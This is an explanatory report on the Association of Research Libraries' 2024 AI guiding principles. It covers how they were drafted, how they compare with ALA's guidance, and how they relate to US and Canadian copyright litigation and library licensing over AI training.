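# The Association of Research Libraries' Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence

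## What are the principles, and how were they written?

The "Research Libraries Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence" are seven short statements that the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) issued in April 2024. They cover what research libraries in the United States and Canada intend to teach about artificial intelligence (AI), what they ask of the companies that supply it, how they intend to protect its users, and what they think copyright law and contracts should allow. ARL uses the principles in its policy advocacy and offers them as a statement of shared values, which libraries are not required to follow.

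### ARL and its interest in copyright

ARL is a nonprofit membership body for libraries and archives in major universities, federal agencies and large public institutions. The directors of 42 libraries founded it in Chicago in December 1932, according to the Copyright Society. It had 127 members when the principles came out, and 125 in October 2026 (ARL, 2026). Nearly all of them belong to universities. ARL (2026) counted 114 university libraries among the 119 in its 2025 salary survey. The Library of Congress and the New York Public Library are also members. The principles refer to "libraries" without qualification, but ARL's members do not include town libraries or small colleges. The American Library Association (ALA) represents libraries of every kind in the US.

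ARL trains library leaders, collects data on its members and lobbies governments. In the month it issued the principles, it was also working on web accessibility rules, a draft federal privacy bill and net neutrality (Klosek, 2024, *ARL Public Policy Briefing*). But its longest record is on copyright. ARL's *Research Libraries Prepare for a World of AI-Influenced Research and Scholarship* (2024) calls advocacy for balanced copyright law the association's "historic strength".

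Research libraries collect, copy, preserve and lend works that mostly belong to other people, so copyright law determines much of what they can do. The two legal rules that matter most to them are fair use in the US and fair dealing in Canada. Both permit some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. US courts decide each fair use case on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. Fair dealing covers only purposes listed in the statute, such as research and private study, and the use must be fair.

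Contracts can forbid some of what these rules allow. Much of a modern research library's collection is digital material that the library licenses rather than owns. The licence is a contract with the publisher or vendor that sets out what readers may do with the material. Canadian university libraries reported spending $388 million on licensed resources in 2020–2021, according to a letter that Klosek summarised. She also described a US Copyright Office hearing from April 2024 on text and data mining, which uses computers to find patterns in large collections of works. US rules already let researchers break digital locks for this purpose in some circumstances, but one researcher testified that he could not use the exemption on e-books because the seller's terms forbade breaking the locks, even on a book that his institution had bought.

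ARL takes part in such proceedings mostly through the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA), which represents both ARL and ALA on copyright policy. The LCA petitions the Copyright Office, answers government consultations and joins court briefs. The Canadian Association of Research Libraries (CARL), a separate body with some of the same members, does the equivalent work in Canada.

AI gave both organisations a new reason to defend these rules. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. Developers train it by adjusting a model as it processes a very large body of text, images or other data. Training involves copying that material, much of which is under copyright. Whether the copying needs permission matters both to companies that build commercial systems and to a historian who wants to run a model over a newspaper archive that the library licenses.

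### The seven principles

The published text gives each principle two or three sentences. In plain terms they are:

1. Libraries open up access to AI tools and teach users and staff about them.
2. Libraries work to understand distortion and bias in AI systems, and make users aware of both.
3. Libraries press for openness about the algorithms, training data and methods behind the AI they license.
4. "No human, no AI": people must take part at the critical points of decision.
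5. Libraries put users' security and privacy first, and argue for laws that protect the personal information of users and employees.
6. Copyright law in the US and Canada is flexible and robust enough to handle many of the issues that AI raises.
7. Libraries negotiate to keep licences from restricting the scholarly use of digital information.

Principle 6 also refers to two longer documents, one by the LCA and one by CARL, which go much further than the principle does.

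Sources differ by a day on when ARL issued the principles. Ethical AI and Librarianship's *Research Libraries Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in an online resource guide, gives 24 April 2024 as the date of creation. The librarian Gary Price posted the announcement on 25 April as *ARL Publishes "Research Libraries Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI)"* (2024). ARL's *Day in Review (April 22–25)* (2024), a daily list of library news, also lists the announcement under Thursday the 25th. The document may have been ready a day earlier, but 25 April is the better date for its release.

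### How ARL drafted the text

ARL called for AI principles before it published its own in 2024. In a 2019 issue of its journal, *Research Library Issues*, it urged research libraries to act on AI, "starting with clarifying AI ethics policies, principles, and practices". This was three years before ChatGPT made generative AI familiar to the public. In July 2023 the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA), of which ARL is a member, issued principles on copyright and AI, so ARL already had a position on copyright when it wrote its more general principles.

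ARL's Scholars and Scholarship Committee and Advocacy and Public Policy Committee, both standing committees, led the work. According to ARL's press release, carried by the trade news service Knowledgespeak as *Association of Research Libraries releases Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the committees met several times, held one open office-hours session for the whole membership, and ran an open comment period that drew over 60 comments. ARL said it took these into consideration.

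ARL's *Board Committees and Task Forces*, a roster from about the time the principles were issued, indicates who may have helped write them. Tyler Walters of Virginia Tech chaired Scholars and Scholarship, and Adriene Lim of the University of Maryland chaired Advocacy and Public Policy. Each committee had 12 members, excluding ex officio members and board liaisons. Only two of the 24 came from Canadian universities, Waterloo and Ottawa, and both served on Scholars and Scholarship. The advocacy committee's 12 members all came from American universities, although Susan Haigh, CARL's executive director, sat on it ex officio. The roster is an imperfect guide to authorship because 11 of the 24 members had terms that began only in 2024, and ARL has not said when drafting started.

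ARL does not appear to have released the drafts, the comments or any account of what the comments changed. It is not clear how many of the 60 or so came from member libraries, or whether people outside ARL could comment. There is no public sign that the full membership voted on the text, although ARL does announce such votes on other matters. In autumn 2025, for example, it reported that members had voted to invite Clemson University's libraries to join and had elected the next year's board. It is therefore safest to say that two committees wrote the principles after consulting the members, and that how widely the members agreed with the result is unknown.

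At about the same time, ARL was running a separate, larger consultation on AI. It worked with the Coalition for Networked Information, a partner organisation, to draw up scenarios of how AI might change research by 2035. ARL says the project gathered input from over 300 people through focus groups, workshops and interviews. The scenarios were meant to help libraries plan for several possible futures, whereas the principles set out a position.

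### What ARL knew of its members' views

ARL had some evidence of what its members thought about AI before the principles came out. In *Evolving AI Strategies in Libraries*, Lo and Hudson Vitale (2024) compared two short polls, both sent to all 127 people who represent member libraries in ARL. In April 2023, 20 replied. In December 2023, 74 began the questionnaire and 59 completed enough of it to be included in the analysis, though only about 40 reached the last question.

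| | April 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected effect of generative AI on library services in the next 12 months** | | |
| Very positive | 10% (2) | 18% (10) |
| Somewhat positive | 55% (11) | 67% (38) |
| Neutral | 35% (7) | 14% (8) |
| Somewhat negative | 0% (0) | 2% (1) |
| **What the library was doing about it** | | |
| Actively implementing | 10% (2) | 12% (7) |
| Exploring uses | 30% (6) | 60% (34) |
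| Considering it for the near future | 30% (6) | 23% (13) |
| Little interest | 15% (3) | 5% (3) |
| No plans | 15% (3) | 0% (0) |

The clearest change is that the share of libraries exploring possible uses of AI doubled. Nobody in December reported having no plans. Lo and Hudson Vitale also saw libraries moving from exploration to active implementation, but the share implementing AI rose only from 10% to 12%, which hardly supports this.

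The finding of growing confidence is also uncertain. Positive answers rose from 65% to 84%, but each respondent in the April poll accounts for five percentage points, and four more positive answers that month would have closed the gap. Different people may have answered the two polls. Leaders with an interest in AI were probably more likely to reply, and 107 of the 127 did not reply in April. The leaders' answers also can't be taken as the views of library staff. Asked in December to describe their employees' attitudes, one leader reported a staff "mostly split right down the middle" between seeing a threat and seeing a possible tool.

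Some of the answers are similar to the later principles. In December, 35 respondents picked teaching people to evaluate AI answers as one of the most relevant uses of generative AI, which is close to the concerns of principles 1 and 2. Automated cataloguing and chatbots for user support also drew 35 mentions each. In the written comments, several leaders raised the ethics of AI, and one worried about vendors developing AI tools without libraries' active involvement, which principle 3 partly addresses.

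However, neither questionnaire included a question about copyright, licences or whether ARL should issue principles at all. The polls therefore don't measure members' opinion of principles 6 and 7, where ARL takes its firmest legal positions. ARL also has not said whether the committees used the polls.

### Purpose and status

ARL gave three reasons for writing the principles: to influence policy and argue for responsible AI, to promote ethical and transparent practice, and to build trust among the people and institutions involved in research. It also said it would rely on them in its own advocacy. The content suits that purpose, since Principles 3, 5, 6 and 7 all concern, at least partly, what libraries want from vendors, publishers or legislatures.

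The text is much softer on the libraries themselves. Most of it describes in the present tense what libraries do or believe ("Libraries champion transparency"), and it sets no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. dh+lib's *RESOURCE* notice, written for librarians in the digital humanities, called it "a brief values-statement", which seems right. CARL's *Digest 1 AI Principles* (2025) distinguishes principles, which are high-level and aspirational, from policies, which turn them into rules and procedures that an organisation can enforce. A university library that wants to stop staff from pasting patrons' records into a chatbot needs its own policy, and principle 5 gives it a reason to write one.

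ARL hopes the principles will have influence beyond its own lobbying. A month after releasing them, it called itself a "norm-setting organization" and said it hoped the wider community would use them too. Adoption is voluntary, because ARL gave itself no means of enforcing the principles.

ARL does not appear to have revised the principles. In May 2026, ARL still presented the April 2024 version on its AI page and stated that it relies on that version in advocacy. In October 2026, ARL announced that its board's executive committee had amended a different document, its statement on transparency in licensing, with particular attention to the terms on which libraries may use licensed content with AI tools. Principle 7 covers the same subject, but the committee amended only the licensing statement.

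## What do the principles on access, bias, transparency, human involvement and privacy ask of a library?

Principles 1 to 5 mix things that libraries undertake to do themselves with things they will press others to do. The full wording, which Price reproduced, divides roughly like this:

| Principle | What libraries undertake to do | What they will argue for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | Open up access to AI tools; educate users and information professionals | |
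| 2. Bias | Understand where distortion and bias occur; make users aware of them | |
| 3. Transparency | | Openness about how developers made the AI that libraries license |
| 4. Human involvement | No action stated, only a belief that people should take part in critical decisions | |
| 5. Privacy | Put users' security and privacy first when using AI | Laws that protect the personal information of users and employees |

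The principles assign these commitments to "libraries" rather than to a particular post or department, so each library has to decide whether the work falls to its teaching staff, its systems office or whoever negotiates its contracts. The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, adopted in 2026, covers many of the same topics in far more detail and gives some idea of what the commitments would involve in practice.

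### Principle 1: access to tools, or education about them

Principle 1 opens with a promise to "democratize access to artificial intelligence tools and technology". The next sentence is about teaching people the skills they need in a society that relies on AI, and the last is about inclusivity in general terms. ARL does not say which tools a library should provide or who should pay for them. It is also unclear whether the promise covers only a university's own members or the "all people" of the opening sentence. A library that ran good workshops but bought no tools could reasonably claim to have kept most of principle 1.

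Payment matters because the better tools cost money, and the library is often not the buyer. Boise State's *ChatGPT Edu* page lists the university version of OpenAI's chatbot at $240 a year. A department or college has to buy the licence, which comes with a monthly usage limit. The University of Connecticut announced two levels of pricing in *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions* (2026). From July 2026, a set price would cover basic models and a few advanced features, and people who wanted the advanced models would pay extra for each use. Under either arrangement, two students at the same university can have quite different access.

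Few libraries could take over paying for AI tools. In Ithaka S+R's *US Library Survey 2025* of 483 library leaders at four-year colleges and universities, 81% named lack of money as a main constraint on changes they wanted to make. De Gruyter Brill's *What 311 academic librarians from 31 countries told us about AI*, a survey the publisher commissioned, found that two thirds of respondents' institutions were not considering buying more AI tools. Most institutions that used Microsoft's Copilot paid for it, but far fewer paid for ChatGPT, which has a free version. Many people therefore already have some access to AI tools, on terms that neither they nor the library negotiated.

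ARL has since published a more literal version of the promise in *Strategic Implications of AI Futures for Research Libraries* (Estlund and Hudson Vitale, 2026), which reports on a workshop ARL held in December 2024 to test library strategies against its four AI scenarios. Participants working on one scenario proposed that libraries negotiate campus-wide bulk licences so that students from all economic backgrounds could use premium tools. Participants also listed libraries' limited ways to raise revenue as an obstacle to paying for such access.

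Education takes fewer resources, but libraries are not yet confident that they do it well. In Ithaka S+R's survey, 72% of leaders rated supporting students' AI literacy as highly important, while 31% said their staff did very or extremely well at helping students judge AI-generated content. The leaders were giving opinions of their own libraries, most of which are outside ARL.

### Principle 2: understanding bias and warning users

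Principle 2 commits libraries to understanding bias and warning users about it, but not to rejecting biased tools. This makes some sense, because the principle describes all AI as inherently susceptible to distortion, so a ban on biased tools would be a ban on AI. But ARL does not define "bias" or "distortion", or say how much bias is too much, so a library has to choose its own standard for judging tools.

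Suppose a library's search assistant consistently ranks English-language articles above equally relevant ones in Spanish. The library could study the problem, describe it in an online guide and keep the assistant running. That would satisfy principle 2, but most users would never open the guide and would still see fewer Spanish articles.

ALA asks for more than ARL does. Library workers should check AI systems for bias before adopting them and audit them regularly afterwards, including those used for cataloguing and reference work. In search and ranking features, they should look for patterns that make particular languages, authors or viewpoints harder to find, and they should keep a predictable, non-personalised way of searching alongside the AI. A review can lead the library to remove the tool. An ARL member that wants a similar rule has to write its own, as San Diego State University's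 library did with a scoring sheet.

Audits depend on access to the system, which vendors may limit. When they do, ALA advises libraries to record the limitation and examine what they can see, such as the tool's outputs and users' complaints. A library also can't fully understand the bias in a model if the developer won't describe the training data, so meeting principle 2 depends partly on principle 3.

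### Principle 3: openness about the AI "that we license"

Principle 3 commits libraries to "advocate for openness and transparency in algorithms, training data, and methodologies". This is a bargaining position, so a library meets the commitment by asking the vendor for this information, even if the vendor refuses to provide it. Nothing in the text requires the library to reject the deal.

The commitment in principle 3 applies to AI technologies "that we license", so it does not cover the free chatbots that students sign up for on their own. If "we" means libraries, it does not cover software that other parts of the university buy either. De Roo (2026) observed in *Legitimate but Not Loved*, an article about the De Gruyter Brill survey, that AI increasingly enters universities inside campus-wide software packages, without going through the library. Librarians will probably still have to answer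 questions about those packages.

The specific commitment also doesn't cover tools that a library builds itself, though the principle's opening line about championing transparency is broad enough to include them. This gap will matter more if libraries build AI services on their own collections, as Estlund and Hudson Vitale encourage them to do. They also recommend that libraries publish an annual report on their use of AI tools, their data practices and the results for equity, which Principle 3 does not require.

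Even in products that a library licenses, AI features can appear without anyone having chosen them. Stony Brook University's libraries have publicly acknowledged that this happened with many of their subscribed tools. Principle 3 covers these tools, but the library can no longer question the vendor before signing, when the vendor has most reason to answer. Estlund and Hudson Vitale advise libraries to inventory such features, test them before release and set criteria for switching them off. They found this to be the least developed part of libraries' work on collections and technology, but they relied mostly on public web pages, which they warn miss much of what libraries do internally.

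The principles create no legal right to information, so what a library can demand depends on its contract and bargaining power. A library can realistically ask how a product handles data, because the vendor controls that. ALA's list of the main questions includes whether the AI is on by default, whether the library can disable it, whether the system logs prompts or uses them for training, and how long the vendor keeps them. American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* similarly advises that a vendor that promises to anonymise data should be able to say which fields it removes. Principle 3 covers how developers created the AI and doesn't mention these data practices. It also doesn't cover openness about contract terms, which ARL addresses in a separate statement.

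Information about training data is harder to get, because a database company that builds its assistant on another firm's model may not know what went into it. Libraries have a better chance if they ask together. Among leaders in the Ithaka S+R survey whose libraries belonged to partnerships or consortia, 85% said membership had increased their negotiating power with vendors.

### Principle 4: "no human, no AI"

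Read literally, the slogan "no human, no AI" rules out any use of AI in which no person takes part. The explanation that follows calls for human involvement at "critical decision-making junctures", which implies that software may run unattended between them. Unlike the slogan, the explanation seems to allow a library to have an AI system draft catalogue records for a thousand pamphlets overnight and a cataloguer check only the sensitive subject headings.

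Neither version says what makes a decision critical, who judges that it is, or whether the person must approve a step beforehand or may check it later. ALA tells libraries to specify in writing who reviews AI output, what training they need, when they review it and what authority they have to reject it. It also warns that automation pushes most human decisions to the end of a task, which it considers especially harmful in cataloguing. Someone who approves finished records has taken part, but the software has already made most of the choices.

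AI agents make the problem more pressing. An agent carries out a task in several steps and can act in other systems. For example, a researcher might ask one to collect the literature on a drug's side effects. The agent searches six databases through the researcher's library account, discards the papers it classes as irrelevant, downloads the rest and places interlibrary loan requests for anything missing.

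This agent, like almost any other, satisfies the slogan if the researcher's original request counts as the human part, but it couldn't be used at all if a person had to take part in every step. The explanation works better here because it allows the search to run and involves the researcher in the decisions that matter. But somebody has to identify those decisions beforehand, and they may not be the obvious ones. A loan request is visible and easy to cancel, but the researcher may never learn that the agent discarded a paper that could have changed the review's conclusion.

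Estlund and Hudson Vitale treat this as a current operational problem. They write that agents create immediate needs for authorisation (what an agent may do), auditability (a record of what it did), containment (limits on where it can act) and quality control. They propose that each library define which systems and data agents may "access, modify, or act upon without human review". This implies that agents will do some things unreviewed, which fits the explanation of principle 4 but contradicts the strict reading of the slogan. They also want policies that limit or rule out AI in work with culturally sensitive collections or vulnerable people, and wherever human judgement is "non-negotiable". A library would still have to decide where that is, much as it has to decide what counts as "critical".

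The two authors added their advice on agents after the 2024 workshop, following what they call a cursory review of events in 2025 and early 2026. Their only example of an agent in a library is an experiment at Northeastern University that connected one to the library catalogue. They make a good case that libraries need rules for agents, but offer little evidence of how many libraries already use them.

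### Principle 5: privacy, and its conflict with access

The first sentence of principle 5, on how libraries use AI, covers only users, while the second, on privacy laws, also covers employees. The library would therefore lobby for employees' privacy, but the first sentence doesn't require it to protect that privacy at work. If a vendor logged everything that reference librarians typed into its chatbot, the library would have to object only where the logs exposed users. ALA, by contrast, says workers should not enter staff records into an AI system without formal approval.

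Principle 5, on privacy, can also conflict with principle 1, on access. Suppose students want the library to offer a popular free chatbot whose maker stores their conversations. Offering it would let more people use AI, but the company would also collect more of their questions. If the library declines, students who can't afford a paid tool will probably use the free one anyway, with less guidance. The word "prioritize" in principle 5 suggests that privacy should win, but ARL does not rank the principles or discuss such a case. Participants in ARL's workshop noted that consumer tools may lack the privacy that universities need and that faculty may push for them anyway.

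A university can often avoid the conflict by paying. UConn, for example, advertises enterprise-level security as part of its ChatGPT subscription. But principle 1 leaves open who buys the tools. The share of library leaders worried about outside companies' access to information on individual users rose from 30% in 2022 to 50% in 2025, according to Ithaka S+R, which tentatively suggests that AI is part of the reason.

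Under ALA's clearer rule, a library that can't determine how a system collects, stores or uses data should delay, limit, refuse or stop its use. But ALA also wants librarians to teach people who use AI anyway how to protect themselves, without shaming them. A library could therefore refuse to provide the free chatbot and still run a class on using it safely, which would preserve the educational half of principle 1 but reduce access.

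### What ALA's guidance adds, and what it lacks

ALA's Council set up a working group in 2025, which grew to 30 members and gave all ALA members a month to comment on its draft. McAuley and Sanchez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy Working Group, Report to Council*, put the result to the Council at ALA's annual conference that June, and ALA announced its adoption on 16 July. They also named the Information Technology Advisory Committee to follow developments in AI and propose revisions. ALA set no timetable, so the committee's effect is not yet clear. ARL has announced no equivalent arrangement for its principles.

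ALA's guidance has separate sections on sustainability and labor, which ARL's principles don't cover. NISO's *ALA Releases Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) counts both among ALA's core values, but the guidance's introduction lists sustainability and not labor. On sustainability, ALA tells libraries to require vendors to estimate carbon impact and water use, and to prefer smaller models built for specific tasks. On labor, it says libraries should consult the workers affected and not use AI to justify cutting staff. They should also avoid buying from vendors that can't document ethical treatment of their workers, including the people who label training data.

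Some of these demands may be too strict to apply. A vendor that can't describe its supplier's training data is unlikely to know what the supplier paid its data labellers, and a library that insisted on an answer might find very little to buy. ALA partly allows for this by telling libraries that don't control a purchase to record their concerns and raise them with whoever does.

ALA also defends a library's right to refuse a product, calling a considered refusal "an affirmative professional choice". Estlund and Hudson Vitale accept refusal in particular settings but consider wholesale refusal to engage with AI inconsistent with a librarian's responsibilities. The two positions are fairly close, because ALA is mostly discussing products and wants all staff trained whether or not their library adopts AI. They would differ on a librarian who refused to engage with AI at all. ARL's principles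 don't address refusal by libraries or their staff.

ARL's text has other advantages. It covers Canada as well as the US, and it is short enough to give to a legislator. It also takes positions on copyright and licences. ALA's guidance barely covers either subject, mentioning intellectual property only once, in an appendix, as an example of an ethical issue that arises when developers harvest data at scale.

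## What do the principles say about copyright, AI training and licences, and has it held up?

Principle 6 calls US and Canadian copyright law "flexible and robust enough" to deal with "many" of the copyright questions that AI raises, and adds that libraries have a stake in keeping their rights for nonprofit research and education. It does not say that training an AI model is fair use. According to Knowledgespeak, it cites two documents, the LCA's 2023 principles and CARL's response to a Canadian consultation on generative AI. The word "many" leaves room for issues that the law handles badly. A court could also rule against an AI company without contradicting principle 6, since the ruling would be an example of existing law dealing with a copyright question. Courts can, however, test the LCA's claim about fair use.

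### The LCA's argument

The LCA's text, which Currier (2024), in *Library Copyright Alliance Principles for Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, reposted, says that copying works to create large language models "generally is a fair use". The Library Copyright Alliance's *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment*, an article from the same month, drops the qualifier and calls it "an established fair use". Both separate what a model takes in from what it puts out. On what goes in, the argument runs like this:

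1. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, a federal appeals court in New York held that copying vast numbers of books for "non-expressive" uses, such as search and text mining, was fair use.
2. Training a language model is a use of the same kind, so it is generally fair too.
3. A model takes in tens or hundreds of millions of works. Each contributes almost nothing, so paying for them is neither appropriate nor feasible.
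4. Owners who object can use technical means such as the Robots Exclusion Protocol, a file on a website that tells automated visitors what to leave alone.

The LCA sides with copyright owners on AI output. It says that if a model produces something substantially similar to the protected expression in a work it ingested, the output infringes. The owner can then sue both the AI company and the user who wrote the prompt.

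The argument depends mostly on the second step. A search index shows a reader which books contain a phrase, while a generative model writes new prose that some people may read instead of the books. The New York court did not have to consider that kind of substitution. The fourth step has held up poorly, partly on ARL's own evidence. ARL's *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026) describes bots that swarm library websites and ignore these voluntary signals. The signals also don't help a novelist whose book is in a pirate collection.

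The Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) revised its position after the first court rulings, but its *Statement on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (October 2025) still asserts that existing law is adequate. Klosek, ARL's policy director, wrote in Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026) that the LCA had updated its view of training in light of recent decisions, but she still described training as "generally" fair use. A month earlier, ARL had said the statement holds that training "is fair use", without qualification. The revision therefore seems to have added new cases in support of the old conclusion. "Generally" is the safer reading, because Klosek and Blumenthal promised in *Revisiting the Library Copyright Alliance Principles on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) to cover legal questions that the courts had not settled.

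### The Canadian half of principle 6

Principle 6 makes the same claim for Canada on weaker evidence. American rulings do not bind Canadian courts, and fair dealing covers only a fixed list of purposes. Training that fits none of them does not qualify, however fair it might be.

Klosek and McColgan report in *Public Policy Briefing* that CARL, in a consultation on the trade agreement with the US and Mexico, asked the government to retain the current Copyright Act. Because that request concerned trade negotiations, it does not show that CARL thinks the Act needs no changes for AI. The submission that principle 6 cites is more relevant, because any amendment CARL sought in it would limit how far the principle represents Canadian libraries.

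### What the Copyright Office and the courts have said

The US Copyright Office released a "pre-publication" report on AI training in May 2025, after almost two years and 10,000 comments, according to Penn Libraries' *A Look at the U.S. Copyright Office’s Report on AI and Copyright*. The report does not bind courts. The Office concluded that training will often be transformative, meaning that it uses works for a new purpose, but that only some training is fair use. It considers noncommercial research likely to be fair if the output does not reproduce the works. It also concluded that commercial use of huge collections to produce competing material goes beyond established fair use, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally.

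The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, commended the report. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training* called it rushed and said it "misses the mark" on fair use. The report was better for libraries than either reaction suggests, because the Office placed nonprofit research among the uses more likely to be fair.

Two federal judges in California ruled the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use to train on books and to scan print books the company had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated books. Klosek reported in August 2025 that the LCA had joined a brief against letting the authors sue as a class. Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Alsup's reasoning on training.

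In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

By contrast, courts have ruled against the AI developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes to build an AI legal search tool. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors attach to court opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as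 the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The appeal concerned only a partial judgment, so it did not end the case.

The trial judges weighed the four factors as follows:

| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (Bibas's ruling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose of the use | Fair | Fair | Not fair |
| 2. Nature of the work | Not fair | Not fair | Fair |
| 3. Amount taken | Fair | Fair | Fair |
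| 4. Effect on the market | Fair | Fair, on the evidence offered | Not fair |
| **Result** | **Fair** | **Fair** | **Not fair** |

The result follows the first and fourth factors in every case. The second factor favoured the authors in California because books are highly creative, but it did not change the outcome. Copying whole works usually counts against a defendant under the third factor, but all three judges excused it, largely because the public never received the copies.

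The Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) had backed the losing side in *Ross*. Its *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025), filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups, asked the court to reverse. Klosek presented the brief as a defence of public access to legal information, which is a narrower concern than AI training. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also objects to how the court applied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely follows a judge's own sentence is an obvious candidate for that doctrine.

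How much *Ross* matters for generative AI is disputed. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sums up the view of the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group. But Ross's tool was not generative, and Ross meant to compete directly with Thomson Reuters, whose material it used. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A library that built its own legal research assistant from Westlaw headnotes should worry about the ruling, but a linguist who mines headnotes to study legal English has much less reason to.

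Klosek's account of the California cases is too generous to her side. She wrote in Techdirt that the judges held training to be "transformative and therefore fair use". Chhabria's ruling was more complicated than that, and as the Copyright Alliance (2026) points out, the Supreme Court made clear in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* that a transformative use is not automatically fair. Klosek argues much more convincingly that a university's case should be easier, since both cases involved commercial companies and fair use favours research and education.

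### Market harm and the New York Times case

Rightsholders say training harms their market in at least two ways. The first is lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance argues that owners already offer licences for AI training, and this market does exist. Klosek reported in 2024 that Oxford, Wiley and Taylor & Francis had sold AI platforms the right to train on scholarly research. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells one licence covering many publishers' works, added internal AI uses to its university licence from July 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026). These licences weaken the LCA's claim that payment isn't feasible, although licensing use inside a university is far easier than arranging payment for every work used to train a commercial model.

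Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. An owner loses a fee only if the law entitled the owner to charge it, and the court still has to decide whether it did. In *Ross*, however, Bibas counted the potential market for training data.

The second harm is market dilution. A model trained on thousands of romance novels could produce new ones so cheaply that human novelists sell fewer books, even if it never copies a sentence. The Copyright Office accepted this as a harm under the fourth factor, though it conceded that the question was new. Chhabria thought plaintiffs could often win a case by proving it. Alsup compared the argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

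Dilution is hard for the LCA to answer because it argues that complaints about outputs should be judged by the ordinary test for infringement, and the new novels would not infringe. In its 2023 text, the LCA says that society should deal with AI's disruption of professions through measures across the whole economy, such as retraining workers, and not through copyright law. That is a reasonable view of policy, but it gives a judge no legal reason to ignore dilution when considering the market under the fourth factor. A stronger legal reply is that copyright has always allowed new books to compete with old ones, and that the fourth factor should count only sales lost to substitutes for a particular work's protected expression.

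The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft may show which view prevails. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) supported OpenAI, arguing that a misunderstanding of fair use would hold back scientific progress. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the department wants judges to assess training separately from outputs and to address infringing outputs with remedies aimed at those outputs, which is close to the LCA's position. The filing is advisory and appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the filing but still lost.

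On 30 October the LCA joined a brief supporting fair use in the New York case. ARL expects the outcome to influence dozens of similar lawsuits. The trial court sits in the circuit that decided *HathiTrust* and *Google*, so it must follow those precedents and need not follow *Ross*. But the Times may find it easier than the novelists to show harm, because a chatbot's summary of the day's news can replace a visit to the newspaper's website.

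The LCA's claim that AI training is "generally" fair use therefore still fits two trial court rulings, though one came with a warning. The claim is safest for those ARL represents. A university that trains a research model on lawfully acquired works and releases none of the text has a strong argument under every fair use factor except the second, the nature of the copyrighted work. The terms of its licences are often a larger problem than copyright.

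### Principle 7: when the licence forbids what the law allows

Suppose a historian wants to train a small model on 40,000 medical articles, to classify how doctors have described pain over a century. Her library licenses the journals. She will publish only the classifications, so the copying is very likely fair use. But the library's licence forbids using the content with AI tools. If she goes ahead, the publisher can accuse the university of breaking the contract, even if she hasn't infringed copyright. She didn't sign the contract and may not know about the clause.

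Principle 7 addresses the historian's situation. It says that libraries "negotiate to preserve the scholarly use of digital information" and that licences "should not restrict" such use. It does not say that a library must refuse a licence with a restrictive clause, and if the library did refuse, she could lose access to the journals altogether.

US law generally lets publishers do this. According to Authors Alliance, more than forty countries, including those in the European Union, expressly reserve text mining and AI training rights for scientific research. A historian at a European university could probably ignore the clause.

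The complaint is much older than generative AI. Klosek and Teremi (2025), in *AI Is Reigniting Decades-Old Questions Over Digital Rights, but Fair Use Prevails*, trace it to a Copyright Office study from more than two decades earlier. The Library Copyright Alliance's *Library Licenses for Digital Content Undermine Library Rights and Public Policy* (2023) restated it four months before ARL issued the principles. The new element, as Klosek reported, is that some of the publishers selling training rights to AI companies have also added clauses that stop library users from running generative AI on the same kind of material.

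ARL has asked for legislation to stop contracts from removing fair use rights, but said in April 2026 that it "remains unlikely". The request seems to conflict with the LCA's claim that the Copyright Act can handle AI "without amendment". ARL has also joined a letter to Congress opposing amendments that would require permission for training. Its request is compatible with the LCA's claim if the LCA means only that fair use itself needs no rewriting. But fair use is not very robust if a standard contract can remove it, and principle 6 would be more accurate if it included this limitation.

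Without legislation, libraries have to negotiate licence terms on AI. The International Coalition of Library Consortia (ICOLC), whose members negotiate for groups of libraries, published a statement on these terms in 2024. According to infoDOCKET's *International Coalition of Library Consortia (ICOLC) Releases Statement on AI in Licensing*, AI clauses should permit any legal use that supports noncommercial research, teaching, learning and equitable access to information. This is more useful to a negotiator than principle 7 because it describes the clause a library should accept. IPLC, a group of large American research libraries, counted nearly 70 endorsers. LIBER (2025), the association of European research libraries, also endorsed the statement and said that restrictive clauses seem to undermine EU law.

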